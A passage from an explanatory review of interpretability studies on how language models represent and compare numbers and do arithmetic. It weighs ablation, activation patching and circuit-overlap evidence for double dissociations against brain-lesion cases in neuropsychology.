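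The researchers swapped the activity of one circuit between two problems rather than removing these neurons. When they gave the model 347 + 231 = 578 and inserted the units-digit activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the expected result was 573. In addition problems, the swap changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. These results are good evidence that the circuits influence separate digits, but they do not show what the model would lose without those circuits.

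A loss of arithmetic after a large lesion is weak evidence that the lesion was selective, because a large lesion is likely to impair almost any ability. If comparison depends on 50 neurons in a layer, for example, a random 0.2% of the layer would include 0.1 of them on average, while a random 60% would include 30. NAU's large lesion raises the same problem. But if comparison survived such a lesion, that would be strong evidence that it does not depend on the missing neurons.

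Most abilities should survive a lesion of only 28 neurons, so their survival is weak evidence that the lesion was selective unless the researcher also shows that they depend on another small set of neurons in the model. To claim selectivity, the researcher therefore needs to lesion random sets of the same size as a control and test the model on both tasks after each lesion.

Addition may also require fewer neurons than the 60% figure suggests. A Fisher score identifies neurons that carry information about digits, whether or not the answer depends on them, while activation patching measures an effect on the answer. The choice of method also changes how separate the operations appear. Nikankin and colleagues found that the sets for any two operations shared an average of 54% of their combined neurons, so two sets of equal size would have about 70% of their members in common. Baeumel and colleagues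 found that addition and subtraction shared only 9 to 20% of their 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer, depending on the digit position. McCloskey's view that each operation has its own process would look much more plausible for Llama on the second measure than on the first.

### Separating memorized from general weights

BOO lost prayers and nursery rhymes along with her multiplication tables. Her case can be compared with an experiment by Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025). In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they removed the parts of a model's weights that it uses to recite memorized text and then tested arithmetic, factual knowledge and reasoning.

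Weights are the fixed numbers that a model learns in training. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and curvature describes how fast the loss rises when someone changes the weights. For a small step of size ε in a direction d, near a point where the loss is at its lowest,

L(w + εd) ≈ L(w) + ½ε² dᵀHd,

where w stands for the weights and H is a matrix of second derivatives. The larger dᵀHd is, the more the model's predictions depend on that direction.

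A single memorized passage tends to have high curvature in some directions, because a small change in those directions can stop the model from reciting it. These directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and another has a curvature of 50 for one memorized passage and 0 for the rest. Averaged over all the texts, the first has a curvature of 1 and the second only 0.05. Directions that many texts share therefore have a much higher average curvature than those that matter only for individual passages.

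Computing H for a whole model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues approximated it for each weight matrix from about 20 million tokens of text. They split each matrix into components, kept those with the highest average curvature until these accounted for 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They made this edit to two of the three weight matrices in each MLP in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. The calculation did not require a list of memorized passages, but the researchers used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

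### What the edit removed and spared

The edit reduced the share of a set of memorized training passages that the model continued word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For memorized historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The table gives the range of scores after the edit on each kind of task, as a percentage of the score before it.

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
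| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit lowered accuracy from 23.4% to 15.8% on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, but barely changed it on the computer science part (26.1% to 26.3%). A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in mathematics, although the edit did make the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

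The percentages for different tasks are not strictly comparable, because guessing helps more on some than on others. In one of the reasoning tests, the model has to judge whether a logical expression is true or false. A model that scored 70% on such a test and then lost the ability entirely would still score 50% by guessing, which is 71% of its original score. If it instead kept 95% of its original score, it would have lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Reasoning still held up much better than arithmetic, but the gap may be smaller than it appears in the table.

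One word problem shows how narrow the damage could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost arithmetic because it had memorized the problems, or because it calculates with directions that few other tasks use. Their method cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because a direction that matters for only a small share of texts will look flat on average even if it holds a general procedure for adding. The specialized neurons in Llama make the second explanation plausible, though OLMo may work differently.

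### How far the edited model resembles BOO

As in BOO, recitation and arithmetic declined together in the edited model while reasoning largely survived. The curvature edit removed most recitation of both the training passages and the historical quotations, much as BOO's loss extended to several kinds of rote material. An earlier method, BalancedSubnet, which learns to suppress a given list of passages, reduced exact recitation of the training passages to 6.0% but left 60% of the historical quotations intact.

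The arithmetic losses fit less well. BOO could still subtract but made mistakes on 2 × 3. The tests on which the edited model did worse include one of two-digit addition and subtraction, and in the sheep problem the model multiplied correctly but failed at the sum. A loss of memorized products would not explain either result. Separate scores for single-digit multiplication and subtraction would allow a better comparison.

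Familiarity also seems to have protected the model's knowledge more than BOO's. After the edit, the model was almost as accurate as before on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the heads of companies, one of the rarest kinds of fact in the test, fell by 78%. BOO lost even very familiar prayers and multiplication products.

BOO could also say which of two numbers was larger, but the main results for the edited model don't include a test of number comparison. The model should still be able to compare numbers if the edit removes only rote material, but if it removes mechanisms that few texts require, rote or not, comparison might decline along with arithmetic, and the model would resemble BOO much less.

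## Changing the magnitude signal that models use to compare numbers

The experiments on arithmetic neurons and memorized text largely left out comparison, so they can supply only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be an intervention that makes a model misjudge which of two numbers is larger but leaves its arithmetic facts intact. Researchers can now change a signal inside a language model so that the model picks the smaller of two numbers, but they scored only comparison in those experiments.

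In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced a circuit that GPT-2 uses for greater-than judgments. They thought it might depend on the orderly way GPT-2 represents numbers, but had difficulty proving this experimentally. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues studied the question in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers.

### How Qwen compares two numbers

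Qwen correctly completed sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is" for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers. Its vectors for the numbers lie along a curve, but it seems to compare them using straight directions.

In layer 13, the vector at the first number's position extends further along a direction u the larger that number is. At the second number's position, another direction, v₂, plays the same role. The model reads from left to right, so it can compare the numbers only when it reaches the second one. Head 14 of layer 14 copies the size of the first number to that position and writes it along a new direction, v₁. The part of the vector that matters for comparison is then

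x = f₁(y₁)v₁ + f₂(y₂)v₂,

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, and f₁ and f₂ are functions that generally rise with them.

The new direction lets the model represent the two sizes separately. If f₁ and f₂ simply divided by 10, the pair 60 and 10 would have the coordinates (6, 1) and the pair 10 and 60 would have (1, 6), so later neurons could detect which number is larger. If both numbers used the same direction, their sizes would add up to 7 in either order. In Qwen, v₁ and v₂ are almost at right angles (cosine −0.08).

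### Switching the answer

Hindupur and colleagues tested these directions by activation patching. They might run Qwen on 99 and 61, then on 12 and 61, where the correct answer is 61. When they copied the value along u from the first run into the second, Qwen answered 12, not 99. The patch had therefore changed which number Qwen treated as larger without turning the 12 into a 99.

The table shows how often each patch made Qwen switch to the smaller number in 400 trials, judged by the first digit of its answer. A blank means the researchers did not report that combination.

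| What the researchers copied | Runs differ in the first number | Runs differ in the second number |
|---|---|---|
| u | 94% | |
| v₁, in the output of head 14 | 46% | 0% |
| v₁, after that output joins the residual stream | 71% | |
| v₂ | 0% | 79% |
| The plane containing v₁ and v₂ | 81% | 95% |
| Whole layer 13 vector at the first number | 7% | |
| Whole layer 13 vector at the second number | 0% | 98% |

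The score for u is less convincing than the score for v₂. Copying the whole vector at the first number, which includes u, switched the answer in only 7% of trials, so the rest of the vector must have counteracted the change. The researchers also found u by training a direction to switch the answer as often as possible, and they acknowledge that such training can find shortcuts that the model does not normally use. v₂ is the direction along which the vectors at the second number vary most, and it switched the answer in 79% of trials without being trained to do so.

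The researchers also varied the two coordinates in the plane of v₁ and v₂, and Qwen's answers changed as predicted from the position in the plane. Changing the position in this two-dimensional plane was enough to control the answer, although the residual stream has 3,584 dimensions.

### The neurons that make the comparison

MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the sizes of the two numbers. Hindupur and colleagues ranked all 37,888 of these neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, once for trials that changed the first number and once for trials that changed the second. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, ranked in the top 20 both times.

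Some layer 14 neurons respond only when a number falls within a certain range, and others compare the two numbers only within such a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these signals, responding one way whenever the second number is larger and the other way whenever it is smaller. They write the outcome along a single direction in the residual stream. This resembles how Llama uses many simple rules to narrow down the answer to a subtraction, although a comparison has only two possible answers.

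To test the 12 neurons, the researchers patched the plane again but froze the neurons at the values they had without the patch. The patch then switched the answer significantly less often, though the paper shows the size of the drop only on a graph. Much of the patch's effect therefore passes through these neurons, but Qwen might still be able to compare numbers without them.

The researchers also set the neurons to zero, which is closer to a lesion, and asked Qwen for the largest of up to 20 numbers, with random sets of 12 neurons as a control. They did not test arithmetic after zeroing the neurons or after any of the patches. They also do not claim that comparison requires the directions and neurons they found, because Qwen may have other ways to solve the task. Showing a dissociation would therefore require stronger evidence that comparison is impaired, as well as tests of arithmetic.

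With three numbers, Qwen seems to compute, at each number after the first, whether that number is the largest so far, again by adding sizes along separate directions. An attention head in layer 20 then uses these results to find the answer. Patching the size directions shifted the scores of the possible answers but seldom changed the answer, so the evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the two-number mechanism.

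### A clear layout that comparison may not use

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct against preregistered hypotheses and criteria. It measured the distances between each model's vectors for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The distances followed the ratio between two numbers much better than the difference between them, so the vectors for 10 and 20, for example, should be about as far apart as those for 100 and 200. Weber's law would suggest this logarithmic layout, which appeared in every layer of the upper half of both models.

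He then looked for a direction that tracked the logarithm of the number and pushed the models' activity along it. The registered version of this test failed. The models compared digits with over 97% accuracy, which left little room for the push to change their answers.

Cacioli repeated the test with harder questions, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. In layer 5 of Llama, the push changed the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, 4.1 times as much as a push in a random direction. In layer 23, where the layout was most clearly logarithmic, the change was 1.1 points, only 1.2 times as much as with a random push. Cacioli concludes that the model uses magnitude to compare numbers in early layers, where the layout is less clear, and not in the later layers where it is clearest.

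The conclusion rests mainly on Llama, because the ratios in Mistral were 2.9 in the earlier layer and 2.3 in the later one. The analysis was also exploratory, and even the largest effect was small. The chosen direction may not be the one the model uses, because each vector has 4,096 coordinates and many directions fit 26 numbers perfectly. Cacioli did not measure arithmetic after the push.

A representation can be clear but unused. Suppose a model stores a number's size in two coordinates, a and b, and its later layers read only a. For the number 7, both coordinates are 7. A researcher could predict the number perfectly from b, but changing b from 7 to 2 would not affect the model's answer.

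Such leftover information is likely in the residual stream, because information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. By layer 15, Qwen has already written the outcome of the comparison along a separate direction, so changing the magnitude signal after that point would be too late to affect the outcome. Layer 23 of Llama's 32 layers may also be past that point. Cacioli suggests instead that the later layout helps the model predict upcoming words. He also notes that later layers could use magnitude in a way that shifting activations along a single linear direction would not affect.

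The question format also affected the scores. When Cacioli asked Mistral which of two numerals was larger and labeled the options A and B, it scored 50%, apparently because it favored one position. Mistral was also one of the models that compared digits with over 97% accuracy in the registered test, so it probably had trouble with the format, although Cacioli attributes the score to a failure to use magnitude information for comparison. A researcher who lesioned Mistral and tested it only with labeled options could not have detected a lost ability to compare numbers.

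### Peaked and monotonic number neurons

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, recorded neurons that respond to numbers in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used sentences such as "The number is 17", with numbers from 1 to 40. Every model had at least one neuron whose activity correlated with the number at 0.68 to 0.98, measured on numbers not used to select that neuron.

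A number neuron can be monotonic, meaning its activity steadily rises or falls as the number increases. It can also be peaked, responding most strongly to one number and less to those on either side, like the number neurons biologists have found in brains. The kind researchers find in a language model depends on how they search. The responses in this table are invented.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with the number |
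|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Peaked neuron | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The peaked neuron responds to number, but its correlation with the number is zero. Wu and colleagues found only monotonic neurons at the top when they ranked neurons by correlation, but they found hundreds or thousands of peaked neurons in every model when they fitted curves that could bend. Peaked neurons made up 43% of the 30 best neurons in Llama-3.1-70B but none of the 30 best in the larger Qwen3 models. The shares also depend on how much better the curved fit must be for a neuron to count as peaked.

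Some of these neurons might detect particular numerals rather than magnitude. Wu and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's responses to numerals, such as 17, with its responses to number words, such as "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the peaked neurons' responses to the two formats had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. The peaked neurons seem to respond partly to magnitude, but in some models their correlation is only modestly higher than that of random neurons.

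Models may use both response shapes to compare numbers. In Qwen, Hindupur and colleagues found layer 14 neurons that respond within limited ranges and layer 15 neurons that respond to the order of the two numbers across the whole range. A search for monotonic responses alone could miss the layer 14 neurons. Wu and colleagues recorded the number neurons without ablating them, so their results do not show which neurons support comparison or arithmetic.

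They also derive a reason why numbers might have a logarithmic layout. Let φ(n) be the position of n on a line from 0 to 1, and let p(n) be how often n occurs in text. The more space the line gives to numbers near n, the more easily a model with limited precision can tell them apart. If the model benefits most from telling common numbers apart, the best spacing is

φ′(n) ∝ p(n),

where φ′(n) is the space around n. If p(n) is proportional to 1/n, then φ(n) grows as log n, and the model's precision follows Weber's law.

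Real text fits this simple theory only roughly. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web documents and found that their frequency fell as n^−0.77. By the formula above, φ(n) would grow as n^0.23, but he estimated an exponent of about 0.01 in the models, which is almost purely logarithmic. The frequency of numbers could explain why the models squeeze large numbers together, but the theory does not explain why they squeeze them so much.

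### Comparisons that models encode but fail to state

A model may compare two numbers internally and still give the wrong answer. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered 50 to 70% of these mixed-notation questions correctly, but made no errors when both numbers used the same notation. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity identified the larger number in 93.5 to 98.9% of cases.

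The classifier might have made the comparison itself. If the activity encodes the size of each number along its own direction, a classifier can subtract one from the other even if the model never does. Yuchi and colleagues checked this by estimating the two sizes from the activity and comparing the estimates. For numbers close in value, the classifier was much more accurate than this method in four of the seven models, so those models had probably already made the comparison.

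If a model starts naming the wrong number after an attempt to ablate comparison, it may have lost the ability to compare numbers or, like GOD and SMA, only the ability to name the right one. To distinguish these cases, researchers could train a classifier on the intact model and check whether the classifier still finds the larger number after the ablation.

Further training closed most of the gap, raising the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the researchers also trained the internal activity to separate the two possible answers. This suggests that better internal representations can help a model answer correctly, but Yuchi and colleagues did not change the activity while the models were answering, and they did not test arithmetic.

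### Separate cues for numbers and units

In Cacioli's experiment, Llama and Mistral did no better than chance at comparing durations and distances, although their vectors for these quantities also had a logarithmic layout. His questions mixed units such as minutes and hours, and he did not run the single-unit version he had planned. The models may have been able to judge magnitude but not convert units.

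Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied this kind of question in seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and units of size s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on

M = log(r₁ / r₂) + log(s₁ / s₂).

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute 1.96 and the units −2, in base-10 logarithms. M is their sum, −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when M was far from zero and made many errors when it was close to zero.

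A model that converted the units exactly would base its answer on M alone. Across all metric lengths, M explained 69% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one quantity over the other. Among close pairs, M explained only 2%, while two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The model seems to weigh these cues against each other, and it makes errors when they nearly cancel out.

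Sasaki and colleagues tested the two cues by taking the difference between the numbers from one question and the difference between the units from another, then inserting both into a third. The model's answer followed these differences more reliably than it followed the total sizes of the two quantities when they inserted those instead. Each cue took up 512 dimensions, so the result does not show that either occupies a small, separate part of the model. The researchers scored only the model's answers to the comparison questions.

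An ablation could therefore impair one part of comparison and leave another intact. A model that no longer represented the difference between two numbers might still choose 2 km over 3 cm because it represented a kilometer as longer than a centimeter. Comparing numerals without units is a better test of whether a model has lost the ability to represent numerical magnitude.

### Whether size and periodic features are separable

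Comparison and addition seem to need different information about a number. A wave of period 10 has the same value for 12 and 62, so it cannot show which is larger, while a linear direction is too imprecise for exact sums. *Convergent Evolution* suggests why training on addition can produce circular representations. Addition, unlike comparison, requires modular arithmetic when a long sum takes up several tokens, because the model has to calculate each token modulo 1,000, starting again from zero after 999.

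These may still be parts of one representation. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in models doing addition has a straight part as well as circles, and Qwen could use a similar straight part for comparison. If so, researchers would need to test whether they can remove one part without damaging what the other does.

Some of Qwen's errors after patching suggest that they can, at least for digits. In one trial, the researchers ran Qwen on 55 and 70, then on 55 and 33. When they copied the whole layer 13 vector at the second number from the first run into the second, Qwen answered 30. It had chosen the second number but combined the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. Over all trials, copying the whole vector produced the expected first digit in 98% of answers but the whole expected number in only 11.5%. Copying only v₂ produced the expected first digit in 79% of answers and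 the whole expected number in 78.5%.

Copying v₂ thus changed how large the number seemed without changing its last digit. Similarly, MAR could read numerals perfectly while insisting that 5 was larger than 6. But Qwen only had to repeat a number already in the prompt, and it may have taken the digits from there. The result does not show that it could still have added or multiplied the number correctly.

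In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared how models represent the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and other properties of numbers. They measured how much of the variation in one task's vectors lay along the main directions of another's. In Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen with extra training on mathematics, this overlap was typically less than 20%. But a linear transformation could bring the vectors from most tasks into close agreement, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. They conclude that the model represents the same relations between numbers along different directions for different tasks.

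If comparison and arithmetic use different directions, an ablation might well impair one and spare the other. But Hu and colleagues made no interventions, and most of their results come from a layer three quarters of the way through the model, which may be after the model has compared the numbers. The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the method searches for the combinations that match best and had only nine numbers to match.

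They also found that the magnitude direction was at 88.8° to the direction that separates odd from even numbers. Parity is the simplest periodic feature, with a period of 2. If d₁ and d₂ are directions of length 1 at an angle θ, deleting d₁ leaves d₂ with a length of sin θ. At 88.8° that length is 0.9998, so deleting magnitude would barely affect parity. The direction for prime numbers was at 68.8° to the magnitude direction and would keep a length of 0.93.

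In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is usually within about 2° of 90°, so the near-right angle between magnitude and parity is not evidence of a special arrangement. The angle shows only that the model does not represent the two along the same line. Hu and colleagues did not test the longer periods that matter for the last digit of a sum.

*Beyond the Readout* divides a number's representation differently, splitting the activity that carries a model's numerical answer into one component that directly affects the next digit and another that affects how the number continues. When the researchers inserted one component from each of two numbers with different first digits, the next digit followed the component that directly affects it. Separability therefore depends on which part of the task researchers measure, because a direction may have little effect on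 the next digit and still matter for the rest of the answer.

Another approach would be to count shared neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* identified the neurons in layer 18 of Llama for each cyclic task separately. All 15 neurons for weekdays, all 16 for months and 25 of the 26 for hours were among the 28 addition neurons. Identifying Llama's comparison neurons in the same way would show whether they overlap with the addition neurons too. Qwen's comparison neurons can't be used for this because they belong to a different model.

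Even a small overlap would still need an ablation test. If the linear and short-period components are separable and addition uses both, the results should look like this.

| Deleted part | Comparison | Last digit of a sum | Rough size of a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight direction for size | Impaired | Spared | Probably impaired |
| Short periodic features | Spared | Impaired | Spared |

Both deletions would then damage addition, so total accuracy on sums could hide a real separation. Multiplication facts would make a clearer test. If a model without its size direction still answered 7 × 8 correctly but chose the wrong number in comparisons, it would resemble MAR, provided that it could still process the numerals and the question correctly.

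## Whether ablating a model is like a brain lesion

A double dissociation requires scores on both tasks after both interventions. The experiments on arithmetic neurons and on Qwen's size directions did not provide all of these scores. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) tested every combination in five models, but it paired arithmetic with language instead of comparison.

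### Arithmetic and language circuits in five models

The models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They completed arithmetic problems such as 2 * 1 + 3. The three language tasks were choosing a verb that agreed with its subject, choosing "he" or "she" to fit a noun such as "mother", and naming the category of something such as a rose.

Each task had 500 pairs of inputs with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are", and "The key on the cabinet" to "is". The researchers treated each model as a network of attention heads and MLPs joined by edges, where an edge carries one component's output to a later component. They scored each edge by

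s = Δh · g,

where Δh is the difference between the sending component's outputs for the two inputs, and g is an average gradient, which shows how strongly a small change at the receiving component would affect the answer. The 2.5% of edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, formed the circuit for that task.

The researchers compared the circuits in two ways. The overlap of circuits A and B is the number of edges in both, divided by the number in at least one:

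overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Faithfulness measures how well a circuit does a task when the rest of the model cannot help. The researchers ran the model on one input of a pair, but on every edge outside the circuit they inserted the activity from the other input. If m is how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_other) / (m_intact − m_other),

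where m_intact comes from the intact model on the first input and m_other from the intact model on the second. Suppose m is 4 for "The keys" and −4 for "The key". If the model gets 1 with only the circuit intact, its faithfulness is 5/8, or 0.63.

The table shows faithfulness in Qwen3-8B. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task that the researchers ran on it.

| Circuit | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out | Verb agreement | Pronouns | Categories |
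|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronouns | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Categories | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuits were almost useless for the language tasks. The separation was less clear in the other direction. The language circuits generally restored between a third and a half as much arithmetic performance as the arithmetic circuit did, but the category circuit in Llama restored more than half as much (0.34 against 0.58), and the language circuits in Gemma restored almost none.

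The language tasks also differ from one another. Qwen's category circuit was barely better at verb agreement than the arithmetic circuits were. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models are organized by ability, with arithmetic largely separate from language. The same scores would also fit a model with many narrow circuits, in which arithmetic is no more separate from other tasks than naming categories is.

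### Why the researchers wrote the sums in words

Arithmetic problems contain digits and the language tasks contain words, so the circuits might differ only because they process different symbols. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem with patients such as GOD and SMA, whose trouble reading numerals looked like a loss of arithmetic. The researchers therefore also used problems written in words, such as "two times one plus three equals", which the model had to answer with "five". The circuit for arithmetic in words did as well on digit problems as the circuit for digits did. The two circuits were also similar in Llama and the smaller Qwen models, though less so in Gemma (0.26 against 0.41). The arithmetic circuits evidently depend more on the need to calculate than on the symbols used.

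A complementary control kept the symbols but removed the calculation by having the models spell out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 in words without solving it. The result was less clear, because the spelling circuit restored 80% as much arithmetic performance as the arithmetic circuit did. The researchers think this happened because a circuit with 2.5% of all edges includes many that spelling does not need. When they kept only as many edges as a task needed for a faithfulness of 0.85, the spelling circuit did worse at the other tasks. They also scored only the first token of each answer, so the spelling task mainly tested whether the model could convert the first number. Arithmetic also requires carrying that number forward, which may explain some of the transfer.

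They also looked for a shared ability to work out structure. In one task, the model had to say which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first, and in another it had to find the main word in the smallest phrase of a sentence. Neither task's circuit worked well on the other task. Surprisingly, Qwen's arithmetic circuit did little better at choosing the first calculation (0.36) than its circuits for pronouns (0.35) and verb agreement (0.31). The model may not work out the order of operations as a separate step, which would fit the evidence that models solve arithmetic with many simple rules.

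### Why low overlap does not prove independence

The circuits for different tasks generally shared few edges, but Kisako and colleagues warn that low overlap does not establish that two mechanisms are independent. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share 10. Their overlap is 10/190, or about 0.05. If those 10 edges bring the words and numerals to the place where the model computes its answer, destroying either circuit would make the model fail at both tasks.

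The faithfulness test leaves one circuit intact and disrupts everything else, whereas a stroke damages part of the brain and leaves the rest intact. The result shows that the arithmetic circuit alone is not enough for verb agreement, though the model might still need part of it. To test for a dissociation in the neuropsychological sense, the researchers would have to disrupt only the arithmetic circuit and score language, then disrupt only the language circuit and score arithmetic.

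In people, the case for separating arithmetic from language is stronger. Kisako and colleagues cite Varley and colleagues (2005), who found that patients with severe difficulty with grammar could still solve problems with nested operations. MAR had the opposite pattern, speaking fluently but failing at subtraction. But the findings from these patients and from the circuit experiment are consistent with the link between arithmetic facts and verbal memory in BOO. The circuit experiment used three-number problems with numbers up to 50, not recall of products such as 7 × 8, and its language tasks did not include recitation.

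The same team had earlier relied on weaker evidence. In *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025) trained a linear classifier to distinguish arithmetic from general language using the activity in three models. For Gemma-2-9B, they report 100% accuracy at every layer after the initial word vectors. But the classifier could also perfectly separate equations in digits from the same equations in words, and in the later experiment the team found that arithmetic in these two forms relies on similar circuits. A classifier can therefore separate two kinds of input even when the model processes them in much the same way. The team acknowledged in the earlier paper that interventions that damage only one ability would be better evidence.

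### Dissociations that single neurons hide

A negative result can also mislead, because two tasks may depend on different directions in the model's activity even if no set of neurons can be removed that harms only one of them. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines modularity as a double dissociation between subspaces, which are sets of directions, and not necessarily between neurons.

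A network with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose that x is the tens digit of a number and y its last digit, and that the neurons' activity is

h = (x + y, x − y).

For 47, this gives (11, −3). Setting the first neuron to zero damages the information about both digits, because neither can be worked out from −3 alone. Deleting the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead leaves (7, −7), which keeps the last digit but not the tens digit. Deleting the direction (1, −1)/√2 has the opposite effect.

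Saha and colleagues search for a matrix Q that turns the activity h into three separate parts,

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest),

where z_A should serve task A, z_B task B, and z_rest everything else. They compare three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each neuron belongs to one part. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activity. A more general invertible matrix allows the parts to lie at angles other than 90°.

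They measure a double dissociation by

D = max(min(a, b) − max(c, d), 0),

where a and b are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations should impair, and c and d are the drops on the tasks they should spare. If the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended ones 10 and 5, D is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. An ablation that damages everything gets no credit for the intended damage.

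The researchers tested small recurrent networks (networks that process their input step by step) with 256 units, trained on 11 tasks. They tried to separate responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus from choosing the stronger of two stimuli, which is a simple magnitude judgment. In networks whose units used the tanh function, ablating the units that seemed most specialized gave D = 0. Searching for the best division of units raised this to only 0.08, but orthogonal subspaces reached 0.37 and more general ones 0.47. Networks that used the softplus function instead already showed a strong dissociation between units (0.59).

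The researchers trained the matrix to find parts that could do each task, and a flexible enough search might produce an apparent division by chance. To guard against this, they measured the ablations on new data. A stronger limitation for the comparison with brain lesions is that they ablated only the small networks. The paper's abstract describes a dissociation between syntax and meaning in language models under ablation, but the main experiments on those models measured which sentences lay close together in each subspace. The researchers suggest testing behavior next.

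A subspace ablation also has no close equivalent in a patient. A stroke destroys neighboring cells and fibers, not a direction spread across a population of neurons. If the brain represented quantities and arithmetic facts along different directions in the same cells, a stroke would tend to damage both, and no pair of patients like BOO and MAR would reveal the division. Such a pair is therefore evidence about the brain's layout as well as about how it processes numbers, but a dissociation between directions in a model isn't evidence about layout.

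### Lesioned models and patients with aphasia

Researchers have compared damaged models with patients most directly in studies of aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads whose removal makes a model's output resemble a patient's speech. The researchers trained a classifier on recordings of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. Some speakers had Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and others had Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. The classifier also learned to recognize output that no patient would produce, such as endless loops and stray brackets.

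The search ranked the heads by the classifier's response to removing each one, zeroed more heads until the output matched the intended type of aphasia, and then restored any that were not needed. It succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models.

The damage was much less selective than the output suggested. When the researchers gave the lesioned models multiple-choice questions on general facts and world history, the median lesion lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.89 nats, the units of natural logarithms. This multiplies the probability by

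e^−0.89 = 0.41.

If the intact model gave the right answer a probability of 60%, the lesioned model would give it about 25%, the same as guessing among four options. The loss varied widely, from a median of 0.11 nats in the Pythia models to 1.59 in Llama-2. The lesioned models also did worse on short tests of comprehension and repetition, with a median of 4 correct answers out of 15, compared with 8.5 for the intact models, so some of the loss may reflect trouble understanding the questions rather than lost knowledge.

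The type of aphasia did not carry over to new prompts either. The lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. Lesions for the two types in the same model also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, three times the overlap expected by chance. The search had found heads that damage language in general when lesioned, and a combination of them that happened to produce the intended type of aphasia on one prompt.

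In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each. They did not choose these lesions for their resemblance to a patient. They scored the models' output for symptoms of aphasia and did the same for 6,000 samples of human speech, mostly from people with aphasia.

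| Symptom | Human samples | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

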